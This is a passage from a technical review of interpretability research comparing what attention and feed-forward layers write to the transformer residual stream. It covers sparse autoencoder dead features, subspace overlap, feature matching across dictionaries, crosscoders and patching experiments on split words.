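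They also trained their own dictionaries at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. With 32,768 features, 64 of them active per token, between 55% and 76% of the attention features were dead, compared with at most 8% of the residual-stream features. But effective rank can't be the only cause of dead features. With only 32 features active per token, 45.7% of the residual-stream features were dead at layer 15 and 0.26% at layer 23, although the residual stream had almost the same effective rank at both layers (3,611 and 3,634).

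One plausible reason some features never learn is that they start in random directions. Wang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders, in which only the $k$ most active features at each token learn from that token. If most of the variation lies in 768 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only $768/4{,}096 \approx 19\%$ of its squared length in those dimensions. A feature with that direction will respond weakly to real outputs, so it may never be among the top $k$ and may never learn.

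Wang and colleagues therefore changed the starting directions. If the columns of $V$ are the 768 strongest directions of the outputs, and each row of $D$ is a randomly chosen decoder direction, they set

$$D \leftarrow D\,V V^{\top}$$

before training and gave the encoder the same directions. This projects every feature into the active subspace, though the feature can still move out of it later. At layer 15, with 50 active features per token, the average number of dead features fell from 16,144 out of 32,768 to just 4. Reconstruction improved as well. A control that used a random subspace made the dictionary worse, so the benefit depends on choosing the subspace that the outputs use.

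The paper's main result is that the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1% in dictionaries with about a million features. This also required SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a feature only when it has been active, because the new starting directions alone still left many dead features at that size. The new starting directions also helped little when training began with many active features per token and gradually reduced the number. Wang and colleagues call the low-rank structure a key cause of dead features in their conclusion, but they also say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

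The live features still lie almost entirely outside the part of the space that attention barely uses. Almost all of them had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with that part, and none reached 0.15. Either that part contains no separate features, or it contains some whose signals are too weak for the autoencoder to learn.

### Does low-dimensional mean separate?

Attention could use 60% of the dimensions and still share all of them with the feed-forward layer. Simple geometry gives a lower limit on the sharing. If two subspaces have dimensions $a$ and $b$ inside a space of $d$ dimensions, then

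$$\dim(A \cap B) \ge a + b - d$$

Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space, for example, must share at least $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ dimension. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss-recovery figures give $a = 0.391 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1{,}602$ for attention and $b = 0.953 \times 4{,}096 \approx 3{,}903$ for the feed-forward layer. The two subspaces must share at least $1{,}602 + 3{,}903 - 4{,}096 = 1{,}409$ dimensions, or 88% of the attention subspace, because the feed-forward subspace leaves only 193 dimensions free.

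This rules out the strictest version of the subspace claim, at least at that layer and for subspaces chosen in this way. We can't put effective ranks into the same formula, because an effective rank of 2,523 doesn't correspond to a particular set of 2,523 dimensions.

The bound also does not determine where most of the variance lies. Suppose attention outputs have a variance of 100 along the first axis of a three-dimensional space and 1 along the second, while feed-forward outputs have a variance of 1 along the second axis and 100 along the third. The two planes must overlap, and they share the second axis, but only $1/101$, or about 1%, of the attention variance lies in the feed-forward plane. For most practical purposes, these outputs are separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, a large part of the attention variance could in principle lie in the 193 dimensions outside the feed-forward subspace.

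Nor does the bound tell us anything about features, because superposition allows different features to share the same dimensions.

### How to test for separation

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces line up. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the standard definition. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ each have perpendicular unit columns that span one of the subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U_A^{\top}U_B$. In the three-dimensional example, the angles are 0° for the shared axis and 90° for the rest.

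*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) combines the angles into a single score:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{\min(a,b)}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

A score of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, and 0 means that they are completely separate. The example scores 0.5. To take account of variance as well, we can calculate how much of one layer's output variance lies inside the other's main subspace. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the attention outputs and $P_B$ projects onto the $b$ strongest feed-forward directions, the share is

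$$\frac{\text{tr}(P_B\,C)}{\text{tr}(C)}$$

The calculation should be repeated with the two layers swapped, because the feed-forward subspace could contain most of the attention variance even if most of the feed-forward variance lies outside the attention subspace.

Both measures need a random baseline. A random subspace of $b$ dimensions contains $b/d$ of any layer's variance on average, so we would expect the 3,903 strongest feed-forward directions to contain 95.3% of the attention variance by chance. The overlap score is equally uninformative at these sizes. Two random subspaces of 1,602 and 3,903 dimensions would score 0.953 on average, and no pair of these sizes could score below 0.88. A better test would use fewer directions, such as the 400 strongest from each layer, because the overlap expected by chance would be about 10% and the two subspaces could be completely separate.

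Very small subspaces can look separate by chance. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) finds that random low-dimensional subspaces of a stream with about 4,000 dimensions are typically 88.7° apart. An angle close to 90° between two layers' small subspaces is therefore not evidence that training has separated them.

Comparing layers of the same type would also be useful. If the attention outputs of two neighbouring layers overlap as little as an attention output and a feed-forward output do, the separation depends more on the individual layers than on their type.

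### Measurements between layer types

Mehendale and Chopra made a related comparison in a one-block transformer trained on modular addition, with a 128-dimensional residual stream. They took the 11 strongest directions of each weight matrix and averaged the cosines of the principal angles.

| Subspaces compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| What attention writes and what the feed-forward layer reads | 0.923 |
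| What the feed-forward layer reads and what it writes | 0.330 |
| Random subspaces | 0.248 |

The feed-forward layer reads almost exactly what attention writes, then writes its own output mostly elsewhere. This suggests that the two write subspaces are largely separate in this model, although Mehendale and Chopra did not compare them directly. The pattern doesn't depend on learning to add, since they found much the same one in networks that had only memorised the training examples. It may well depend on the model having only one block, because no later layer has to read the two outputs together. Language models also have to represent far more than sums, so they may not show the same pattern.

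*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures the residual stream just before and after each layer in two pretrained models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At a bottleneck in the models, attention raised the stream's effective rank by about 5% on average, and the feed-forward layer lowered it by about 7%. Both models showed this rise and fall on all three sets of questions, although the confidence intervals were wide.

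The result is compatible with the finding that attention outputs have the lower effective rank, because a narrow output can make the stream more even by adding to its weaker directions. For example, if attention raised the second singular value in the earlier set from 2 to 5, the effective rank would rise from 2.28 to 2.59. Attention may therefore be writing to directions that are relatively weak in the stream at that point, while the feed-forward layer strengthens directions that are already strong or cancels weak ones. The two layer types would then differ in where they write, but the measurement doesn't show which directions each one uses.

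### Communication channels between heads

The subspaces that matter for a particular task may be much smaller than any of these. Later work applies Elhage and colleagues' term "communication channel" to the small subspaces through which one component passes information to another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such channels between attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They used a composition score for a matrix $W_1$ that writes to the stream and a matrix $W_2$ that reads from it:

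$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, and pairs known to interact scored no higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used the singular value decomposition to split each head into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction. In one head that helps the model avoid repeating "John" in the John and Mary example, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average.

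Removing just the highest-scoring part usually reduced a later head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. The researchers could also switch which name the later head attended to by setting the earlier head's output to different points along its one direction. This direction signaled a position, such as "avoid the first name", whatever the names were. Three such directions together could select items from longer lists. Moving the model's activations to a suitable point in this three-dimensional space raised its accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%, with smaller gains on long lists.

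A channel of one direction takes up only one of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, or about 0.1%. It could easily lie inside a subspace that feed-forward layers also use, and would still work if those layers wrote little along that direction when a head was using the channel. Merullo and colleagues studied only heads whose roles were already known and did not test whether feed-forward layers write to the same directions.

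*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extends the composition score to every pair of components in seven models, including individual feed-forward neurons. If two components are oriented at random, the squared score averages exactly $1/d$. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs differed clearly from this average. Among GPT-2 head pairs in which one head's output could affect the other's values, 25% overlapped more than expected by chance and 65% overlapped less. In the Pythia models, most of the below-chance pairs appeared only after the first thousand training steps. Training can therefore move subspaces apart, so some separation between layer types is plausible.

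The map also includes pairs of a head and a neuron. In the first layer of GPT-2, heads tend to write to subspaces that neurons in the same layer don't read from. Mehendale and Chopra found the opposite in their one-block model.

Wang also used the map to choose two directions that seemed important for induction. Deleting them from the residual stream at every layer removed 82% to 96% of the benefit that six models got from repeated random text, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. However, deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7, which is severe damage, so they must carry much more than induction.

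The map compares what one component writes with what another reads, but the same formula could compare two writers. For an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, the score would be

$$\frac{\lVert W_O\,W_{\text{out}}^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_O\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{\text{out}}\rVert_F}$$

with the same chance level of $1/d$ for its square. This would need no text and very little computing power. It would show whether the weights favour the same directions, and the share of variance could then show whether the layers use those directions on real text.

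## How many features match when the dictionaries are compared directly?

Attention and feed-forward layers can write to the same dimensions and still represent different features, so measuring subspaces can't settle the question. A more direct approach is to learn a dictionary from each layer's output and count the features in one that have a counterpart in the other. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a counterpart, and it needs a baseline because even two dictionaries of the same layer don't fully match.

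### Two ways to match features

Cosine similarity measures how closely the decoder directions of two features align. If both directions have length one, it is their dot product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, or an angle of about 46°. The calculation uses only the dictionaries' weights, so it needs no text, but both dictionaries must describe vectors in the same space.

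Correlation compares when two features fire. If $f_t$ and $g_t$ are their activations at token $t$, and $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ are the averages, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)(g_t-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (g_t-\bar g)^2}}$$

Suppose two features each fire on 100 tokens out of a million, always at the same strength, and share 80 of those tokens. Their correlation is then about 0.8. This method works even when the dictionaries describe different spaces, so researchers could apply it to the Gemma Scope attention dictionaries without retraining them. But it takes a lot of data, as Laptev and colleagues point out.

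The two methods can disagree. A feature that attention copies from another position may keep its direction but fire on different tokens. A feed-forward layer may also respond to an attention feature by writing in a new direction at the same token.

Researchers also have to decide whether several features may share one counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, while a simpler method matches every feature to its nearest neighbour and allows sharing. For dictionaries of the same site, the choice hardly matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both and got sets of matched features that overlapped by 97.8%. The choice could matter more between layer types, where many attention features might share the same nearest feed-forward neighbour.

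### Tracing a feature to its source

Laptev and colleagues compared both layer types with the residual stream rather than with each other. They took a feature from the residual stream after a block and looked for its closest match at three earlier points, which were the residual stream before the block ($R$), the feed-forward output ($M$) and the attention output ($A$). If the feature's decoder direction is $t$, its score at point $P$ is

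$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\; t \cdot v_k^{(P)}$$

Suppose a feature scores 0.2 against the previous residual stream, 0.8 against the feed-forward output and 0.1 against the attention output. The 0.8 means that 64% of the feature's squared length lies along one feed-forward direction. The 0.1 is barely above chance, since the best of about 16,000 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would score about 0.08. These scores suggest that the feed-forward layer has just created this feature.

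Laptev and colleagues distinguish four patterns of this kind, with separate thresholds for "high" and "low" at each layer.

| Previous residual stream | Feed-forward or attention output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | The block passed the feature on |
| High | At least one high | The block processed an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | The block created the feature |
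| Low | Both low | Cosine similarity doesn't explain the feature |

Real features don't always fit the scheme neatly. One feature in layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.82 against a feed-forward feature for datasets and measurements, and only 0.30 against an earlier residual feature for dark matter. Those scores resemble the ones in the example, but Laptev and colleagues classed the feature as processed. They thought the layer had added the idea of measurement to an existing physics theme. A feature in layer 17 scored 0.79 and 0.48, and they interpreted it the same way.

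### Few features from attention in Gemma

To see how common each origin is, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 250 samples from each of four datasets, which covered web pages, simple stories, mathematics and Python code. At five random tokens per sample, they took every active residual-stream feature and checked which of its three closest matches were also active. They labelled a feature "from the feed-forward layer" if only its feed-forward match was active, and "from nowhere" if none of the three was.

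These labels agreed well with the cosine scores. For instance, attention scores differed significantly between features from the feed-forward layer alone and features from both layer types in every dataset and layer tested.

The origins changed with depth, in three rough stages:

- In layers 0 to 5, most features came from nowhere or from the previous residual stream.
- In layers 6 to 15, the shares were fairly stable.
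- From layer 16 on, the share from the previous residual stream grew. The share from the feed-forward layer peaked around layer 18 and then fell, so later layers seem to create fewer new features.

Laptev and colleagues plot these shares without stating the percentages. Overall, "from nowhere" was the largest group, and few features came from attention.

The same feature could have different origins at different tokens. A feature that came from attention alone at one token had a 45% chance of coming from attention and the previous residual stream together at another. The shares therefore describe how often each origin occurs in text, not fixed groups of features in the dictionary.

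The researchers also removed matched features to see whether the residual feature would disappear. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the cosine scores carry causal information. But in most cases the feature disappeared only after they removed all its active matches. After a removal, the feature often stayed active even when none of its matches were, which suggests that the method misses some causes.

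### Is attention's small share real?

Laptev and colleagues warn that the small share from attention may be an artifact of their attention dictionaries, which they trained themselves. The residual-stream and feed-forward dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. A poorly trained attention dictionary would miss many of the features that attention writes, and residual features that came from those would be put in another group.

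They checked this with Llama Scope, which has dictionaries for all three points, and drew different conclusions in different parts of the paper. In the main text, they say the pattern is slightly similar to Gemma's and treat the rarity of attention features as a property of both models. In an appendix, they report that attention features are clearly prevalent in Llama Scope, suggest that their Gemma dictionaries were not trained well enough, and expect the Llama results to be more accurate.

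The appendix's explanation seems more likely. Attention dictionaries are prone to dead features, and a dead feature can't count as an active match. But Llama Scope also differs from the Gemma dictionaries in its model, width and training method, so the check doesn't isolate the cause. So the rarity of attention features in Gemma is not good evidence that attention contributes little to the residual stream.

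### Transitions that cosine similarity misses

Even with well-trained dictionaries, two features can be connected despite having a low cosine similarity. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how often cosine similarity misses a connection. They looked for sets of three features in which a residual feature $s$ from before the block and a feed-forward feature $u$ together predict a residual feature $t$ after it.

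Their main experiment used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features. After filtering candidates by how often the features occurred together in 20 million tokens, they had 262,735 triples. They tested each one by removing $u$ from the feed-forward output wherever $s$ and $u$ were both active, and measuring the change in $t$:

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t \mid s,u]}{\text{std}(z_t)}$$

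Here $z_t$ is the normal activation of $t$, and $\tilde z_t$ is its activation after the removal. An effect counted as strong if it was at least two standard deviations in either direction.

By this standard, 38,125 triples had strong effects. In 88.0% of them, the cosine with $t$ was below 0.7 for both $s$ and $u$, so a search for close matches would have missed them. With a threshold of 0.4, the search would still have missed 62.1%.

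A high cosine was much more informative than a low one. Of the triples in which $u$ and $t$ had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. Cosine similarity identifies features that a feed-forward layer writes directly into the residual stream, but these account for a minority of the strong effects.

One reason is that two features can activate a third without closely resembling it. Let $s = (1, 0, 0)$, $u = (0, 1, 0)$ and $t = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$, and suppose that $t$ fires when its dot product with the residual stream exceeds 0.9. The cosine of $t$ with each of the other two is 0.6, so if only one of them is present, with strength 1, the dot product is 0.6 and $t$ stays off. If both are present at strength 1, the dot product is 1.2 and $t$ fires. Removing $u$ then switches $t$ off, although neither $s$ nor $u$ is similar enough to $t$ to count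 as a match at the usual threshold.

The test also counted effects in which $u$ suppresses $t$, which a search for high positive cosines isn't designed to find. The 38,125 triples are not all separate connections, because the same $u$ and $t$ can appear with several residual features.

In Gemma 3 4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples that ranked highest for interaction, meaning that $s$ and $u$ together predicted $t$ better than their separate effects would suggest. Of the 12,139 strong effects, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7, and 18.9% had both below 0.4. Ranking by the cosine between $u$ and $t$ would have found 68.2% of the strong effects. Cosine similarity did better here than in Pythia, but the two results are hard to compare because of how the triples were selected.

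Droste and colleagues studied only feed-forward outputs. The same problem probably affects attention, which also adds its output to a stream that already contains other features, but their results can't show whether cosine misses more connections for attention than for feed-forward layers. Some of the features that Laptev and colleagues labelled "from nowhere" may well have come from one of the two layers in a way that no single match reveals.

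### When only the random seed differs

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched features between the dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

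Suppose that 20% (an invented figure) of the features in an attention dictionary had a close match in a feed-forward dictionary. With a baseline of 42%, that would be about half the rate we would expect from identical layers. But the right baseline varies a lot. It was only 4.81% for the much wider Gemma 3 4B dictionaries from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*.

Gerasimov and colleagues found higher figures for the residual stream of GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features with different seeds and measured how often each feature reappeared, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a feature had a match in 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

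The share of features that match between seeds also depends on the type of dictionary. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work found more than 90% of features shared between seeds in GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries that used ReLU. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones. In GPT-2, 81% of the features in a ReLU dictionary were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK dictionary with about the same number of active features, but the ReLU dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately.

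Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, while more features or more active features per token reduced it. Feed-forward dictionaries overlapped more than residual-stream dictionaries in GPT-2 and the small model SmolLM, but not in Pythia, so a baseline from one site can't be used for another.

A feature without a match can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic description predicted where it would fire with 86.5% accuracy, yet its counterpart in the other dictionary had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside words. If this had been an attention feature with no feed-forward counterpart, researchers might have concluded that it was unique to attention.

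Sharing a seed can instead make dictionaries look too similar. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every dictionary. Paulo and Belrose argue that this probably helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers. It may also have affected Laptev and colleagues' work, because the residual-stream and feed-forward dictionaries they used have the same shape and could have started from the same directions. If their own attention dictionaries started from different directions, the comparison would have favoured feed-forward matches.

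### Why attention may have a lower baseline

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, those that fail to reappear under a different seed, had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the maximum, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The unstable features from different seeds also occupied much the same subspace. The dictionaries seem to cover the same region each time but divide it into different features.

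They demonstrated this mechanism with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 true features, 80 could point anywhere and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the low-rank regions in real models may come partly from attention outputs, which Wang and colleagues found to use fewer dimensions than feed-forward outputs. If so, attention dictionaries should vary more between seeds. That variation alone could make an attention dictionary match a feed-forward dictionary poorly, even if both layers used the same features. Comparing the subspaces that groups of features span would be less sensitive to this problem.

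Weighting each feature by its effect on the model would also help. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them did less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Their automatic descriptions were also more superficial, with 38.9% containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

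### Dictionaries of untrained models

A dictionary can have features that seem meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as before. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, which agrees with an earlier result by Heap and colleagues. Text has patterns of its own, and a random network preserves some of them, since every occurrence of the same word, for example, starts from the same embedding.

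Stability between seeds distinguished the two models much better. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the trained model's dictionaries kept a large set of stable features, while most of the random model's stable features disappeared. Before claiming that a feature belongs to attention, researchers should therefore check both that it reappears in other attention dictionaries and that it has a clear description.

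This control used only the residual stream. It would also be useful for comparing layer types, because attention mixes information from several positions even in an untrained model, so its output will differ from the feed-forward output. Any difference that also appears between the dictionaries of an untrained model comes from the architecture or the text.

### One test for all three sites

Another approach is to give dictionaries from different sites the same task. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features distinguish the meanings of a word. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer space and a gap between teeth.

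For each sentence, they found the most active feature at the target word. Ideally, this would be the same feature when the meanings match and a different one when they don't. Two of their measures are

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{different-meaning pairs with different top features}}{\text{all different-meaning pairs}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{same-meaning pairs with the same top feature}}{\text{all same-meaning pairs}}$$

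Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning, and the F1 score combines precision with recall.

In layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, the attention dictionary had clearly higher specificity than the feed-forward and residual-stream dictionaries, but a lower F1 score. Minegishi and colleagues concluded that attention helps distinguish the meanings of words.

The low F1 score makes this conclusion doubtful. Suppose, using invented figures, that the top attention feature changes in 80% of different-meaning pairs and 70% of same-meaning pairs, while the top feed-forward feature changes in 40% and 10%. Attention has higher specificity, 80% against 40%, but a lower F1 score, 40% against 72%. It also classifies fewer pairs correctly, 55% against 65%, because its top feature usually changes whether or not the meaning does. Minegishi and colleagues calculate that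 a dictionary with random activations would have almost perfect specificity, and they recommend against relying on that measure alone.

The result fits the idea that attention outputs depend more on the surrounding words, while feed-forward outputs depend more on the word itself. But a difference in when features fire doesn't show that the two dictionaries contain different features. The researchers also used the same sparsity penalty at every site, which can produce different numbers of active features.

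The test may not work well for every dictionary. Open dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B classified 51% and 52% of the pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

### One dictionary for both outputs

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It is a single dictionary that learns to reconstruct several sets of activations at once. For an attention output $x^A$ and a feed-forward output $x^M$ at the same token, each feature would have one activation $f_k$ but two decoder directions:

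$$\hat x^A = \sum_k f_k\, v_k^A, \qquad \hat x^M = \sum_k f_k\, v_k^M$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat x^A\rVert^2 + \lVert x^M - \hat x^M\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k\big(\lVert v_k^A\rVert + \lVert v_k^M\rVert\big)$$

Unlike in an ordinary dictionary, the decoder directions can have any length. A feature that only attention writes should have a $v_k^M$ close to zero. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, turn the lengths into a score between 0 and 1. With attention and feed-forward outputs in place of their two models, it would be

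$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert v_k^M\rVert - \lVert v_k^A\rVert}{\max(\lVert v_k^M\rVert, \lVert v_k^A\rVert)} + 1\right)$$

A feature with lengths of 0.9 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward layer would score about 0.17. By their cut-offs, features scoring below 0.3 would belong to attention, those above 0.7 to the feed-forward layer, and the rest to both.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parameters. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their two decoder directions were nearly at right angles. The researchers concluded that the method overstates sharing when the two sets of activations differ substantially.

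The loss function may explain this, because merging two separate features that always fire together at the same strength leaves the penalty unchanged and frees a place in the dictionary. A "shared" feature may therefore be two different features that fire at the same time. This would be a serious problem when comparing attention and feed-forward outputs, because the feed-forward layer takes attention's output as input and may produce something quite different in response.

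Chaudhari and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving some features as shared and forcing each to use the same decoder direction for both models. They also gave the reserved features a lower sparsity penalty. Earlier work recommended 10% to 20% of the normal penalty, but they needed about 70%, perhaps because they had trained their models independently instead of fine-tuning one from the other. Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and had 18,940 shared features, along with 3,226 specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. Even then, the shared features they had not reserved had low cosine similarity between their decoder directions in the two models, and some pointed in opposite directions.

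The penalty can also cause the opposite error, making a shared feature look exclusive to one output. If a feature contributes only a little to the other output, shrinking its decoder direction for that output to zero may reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Differences in scale between the two outputs could make this worse, so researchers would need to rescale them before training.

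A crosscoder study of the two layer types should therefore report the cosine between $v_k^A$ and $v_k^M$ alongside $\Delta_k$. If both vectors are long and point in similar directions, the layers are probably writing the same feature. If both are long but at right angles, the feed-forward layer may be responding to attention or expressing the same content in a new direction. Researchers could estimate the bias by training a second crosscoder on attention outputs paired with feed-forward outputs from unrelated tokens, where any features it classes as shared must be errors.

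## Do interventions show the two layer types doing different work?

Comparing dictionaries can show which features look alike, but not what the model uses them for. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts on which it fires or the words it promotes, and neither establishes its role. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that changing some of the features that fire on plural nouns in Pythia-70M has no effect on whether the model chooses a singular or plural verb, so the model uses only some of these features to make that choice.

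A feature can also affect the output without having the role we would expect. When Solinsky and Pakhomov switched on feature 961 of the fifth feed-forward layer at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees", the model strongly favoured plural verbs. But without this intervention, the feature follows the number of "dog", while the next verb has to agree with "man". They concluded that the model doesn't use the feature for this kind of agreement.

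Ablation removes a contribution to show how much worse the model does without it, while activation patching shows how much of the difference between two prompts an activation accounts for. Feature 961 shows that researchers also need to check how a feature behaves in ordinary text.

### How a model puts a split word together

The most detailed test of local mixing uses words split into pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, such as "table", and fed them to the model as two tokens, such as "ta" and "ble". They used the whole word as the reference for a score called canonicity, which is the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the whole word. Canonicity also predicts the model's output. The top next-token prediction matched the whole word's 78% of the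 time for the fifth of splits with the highest scores, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

Some splits work much better than others. "Po-or" scores 0.91, for example, and "err-or" only 0.48. Busigin and Pinter used this variation to build more than 12,000 pairs, each with one successful and one failed split. The pairs are of two kinds:

- Pairs that share the last token, such as "po-or" and "err-or". The vector at the second position starts out the same in both, so any difference there has to come through attention.
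- Pairs that share the first token, such as "fo-lder" (0.94) and "fo-od" (0.51). Attention reads the same "fo" in both, so the difference starts at the second position itself.

They then copied one layer's output at the second position from the successful split into the failed one. If the patch worked, the model would end up with a vector for "poor" although it had read "err-or". With $t$ as the similarity to "poor" before the patch, $p$ as the similarity after it, and $s$ as the successful split's own score, the share of the gap closed is

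$$\frac{p - t}{s - t}$$

In one set of results, patching attention raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap ($0.25/0.47$). The results for the two kinds of pair were almost opposite.

| Output patched | Pairs that share the last token | Pairs that share the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| Feed-forward | 28% at most (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

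The patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, the model's top prediction matched its top prediction for the other word, written whole, in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. A patch from an unrelated word raised the figure only to 3.9%. The feed-forward patch had a similar effect to the attention patch.

When two words share their first token, attention's output is nearly the same in both runs (an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens), so patching it changes very little. The 1% therefore doesn't mean that attention is unimportant for these words. Busigin and Pinter propose that attention brings information about the first token to the second token's position, and the feed-forward layer then combines it with the second token.

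### How strong is the evidence for each stage?

The evidence for the attention stage is strong. Three heads account for 39 of the 53 percentage points. Patching their value vectors at the first piece has almost the whole effect, while patching their queries, keys or attention weights does very little. The heads therefore attend in much the same way in both runs but carry different information. Their output is only slightly aligned with the embedding of the whole word (cosine 0.053), so attention doesn't produce a finished word.

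Attention does this far more for split words than for ordinary pairs of words. When Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

The role of the feed-forward stage is less certain. In the "fo-lder" case, the patched output might contain only the information that the second piece is "lder", leaving later layers to combine it with "fo". Patching in the feed-forward output from a different word that ends in "lder" would test this. If that closed as much of the gap, the layer would be passing on the second piece rather than building "folder". The other pairs show that feed-forward outputs depend partly on the first piece, which would be necessary if the layer combined the two.

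Removing the layer 1 feed-forward output at the second position lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop from removing any one feed-forward output. Most of the similarity remained, so other layers must also contribute to it. When Busigin and Pinter instead multiplied the output by factors between 0 and 4, canonicity changed smoothly and peaked at the normal strength. They argue that the absence of a threshold rules out the discrete key-value lookup that Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed for feed-forward layers. This conclusion seems too strong, because the scaling happens after the neurons have fired. If the layer had looked up a stored vector, shrinking that vector would also have a gradual effect. Scaling the layer's input would be a better test.

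Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all 12 models they tested, but at different depths. The process was mostly complete within one to five layers in six models that encode the relative distance between tokens by rotating queries and keys. It took five to ten layers in five models with older designs that add a learned vector for each absolute position. In words split into up to six pieces, the middle pieces relayed information about the first.

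The experiments use only ordinary words split artificially. Rare names and technical terms, which a model always receives in pieces, have no whole-word token to compare with, so we don't know whether the model processes them the same way. For the words tested, both layer types contribute to local mixing: attention brings in information from the neighbouring token, and feed-forward layers probably do much of the combining. This supports the claim that the two layer types perform different computations, but it doesn't show that their outputs contain different features, because the patches replaced whole outputs.

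### From plural nouns to plural verbs

Researchers can intervene on dictionary features to find which ones cause a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced methods for finding these features and the connections between them. Earlier circuits consisted of whole heads or neurons, which often have several unrelated roles. Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to help a classifier generalise, by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to its task.

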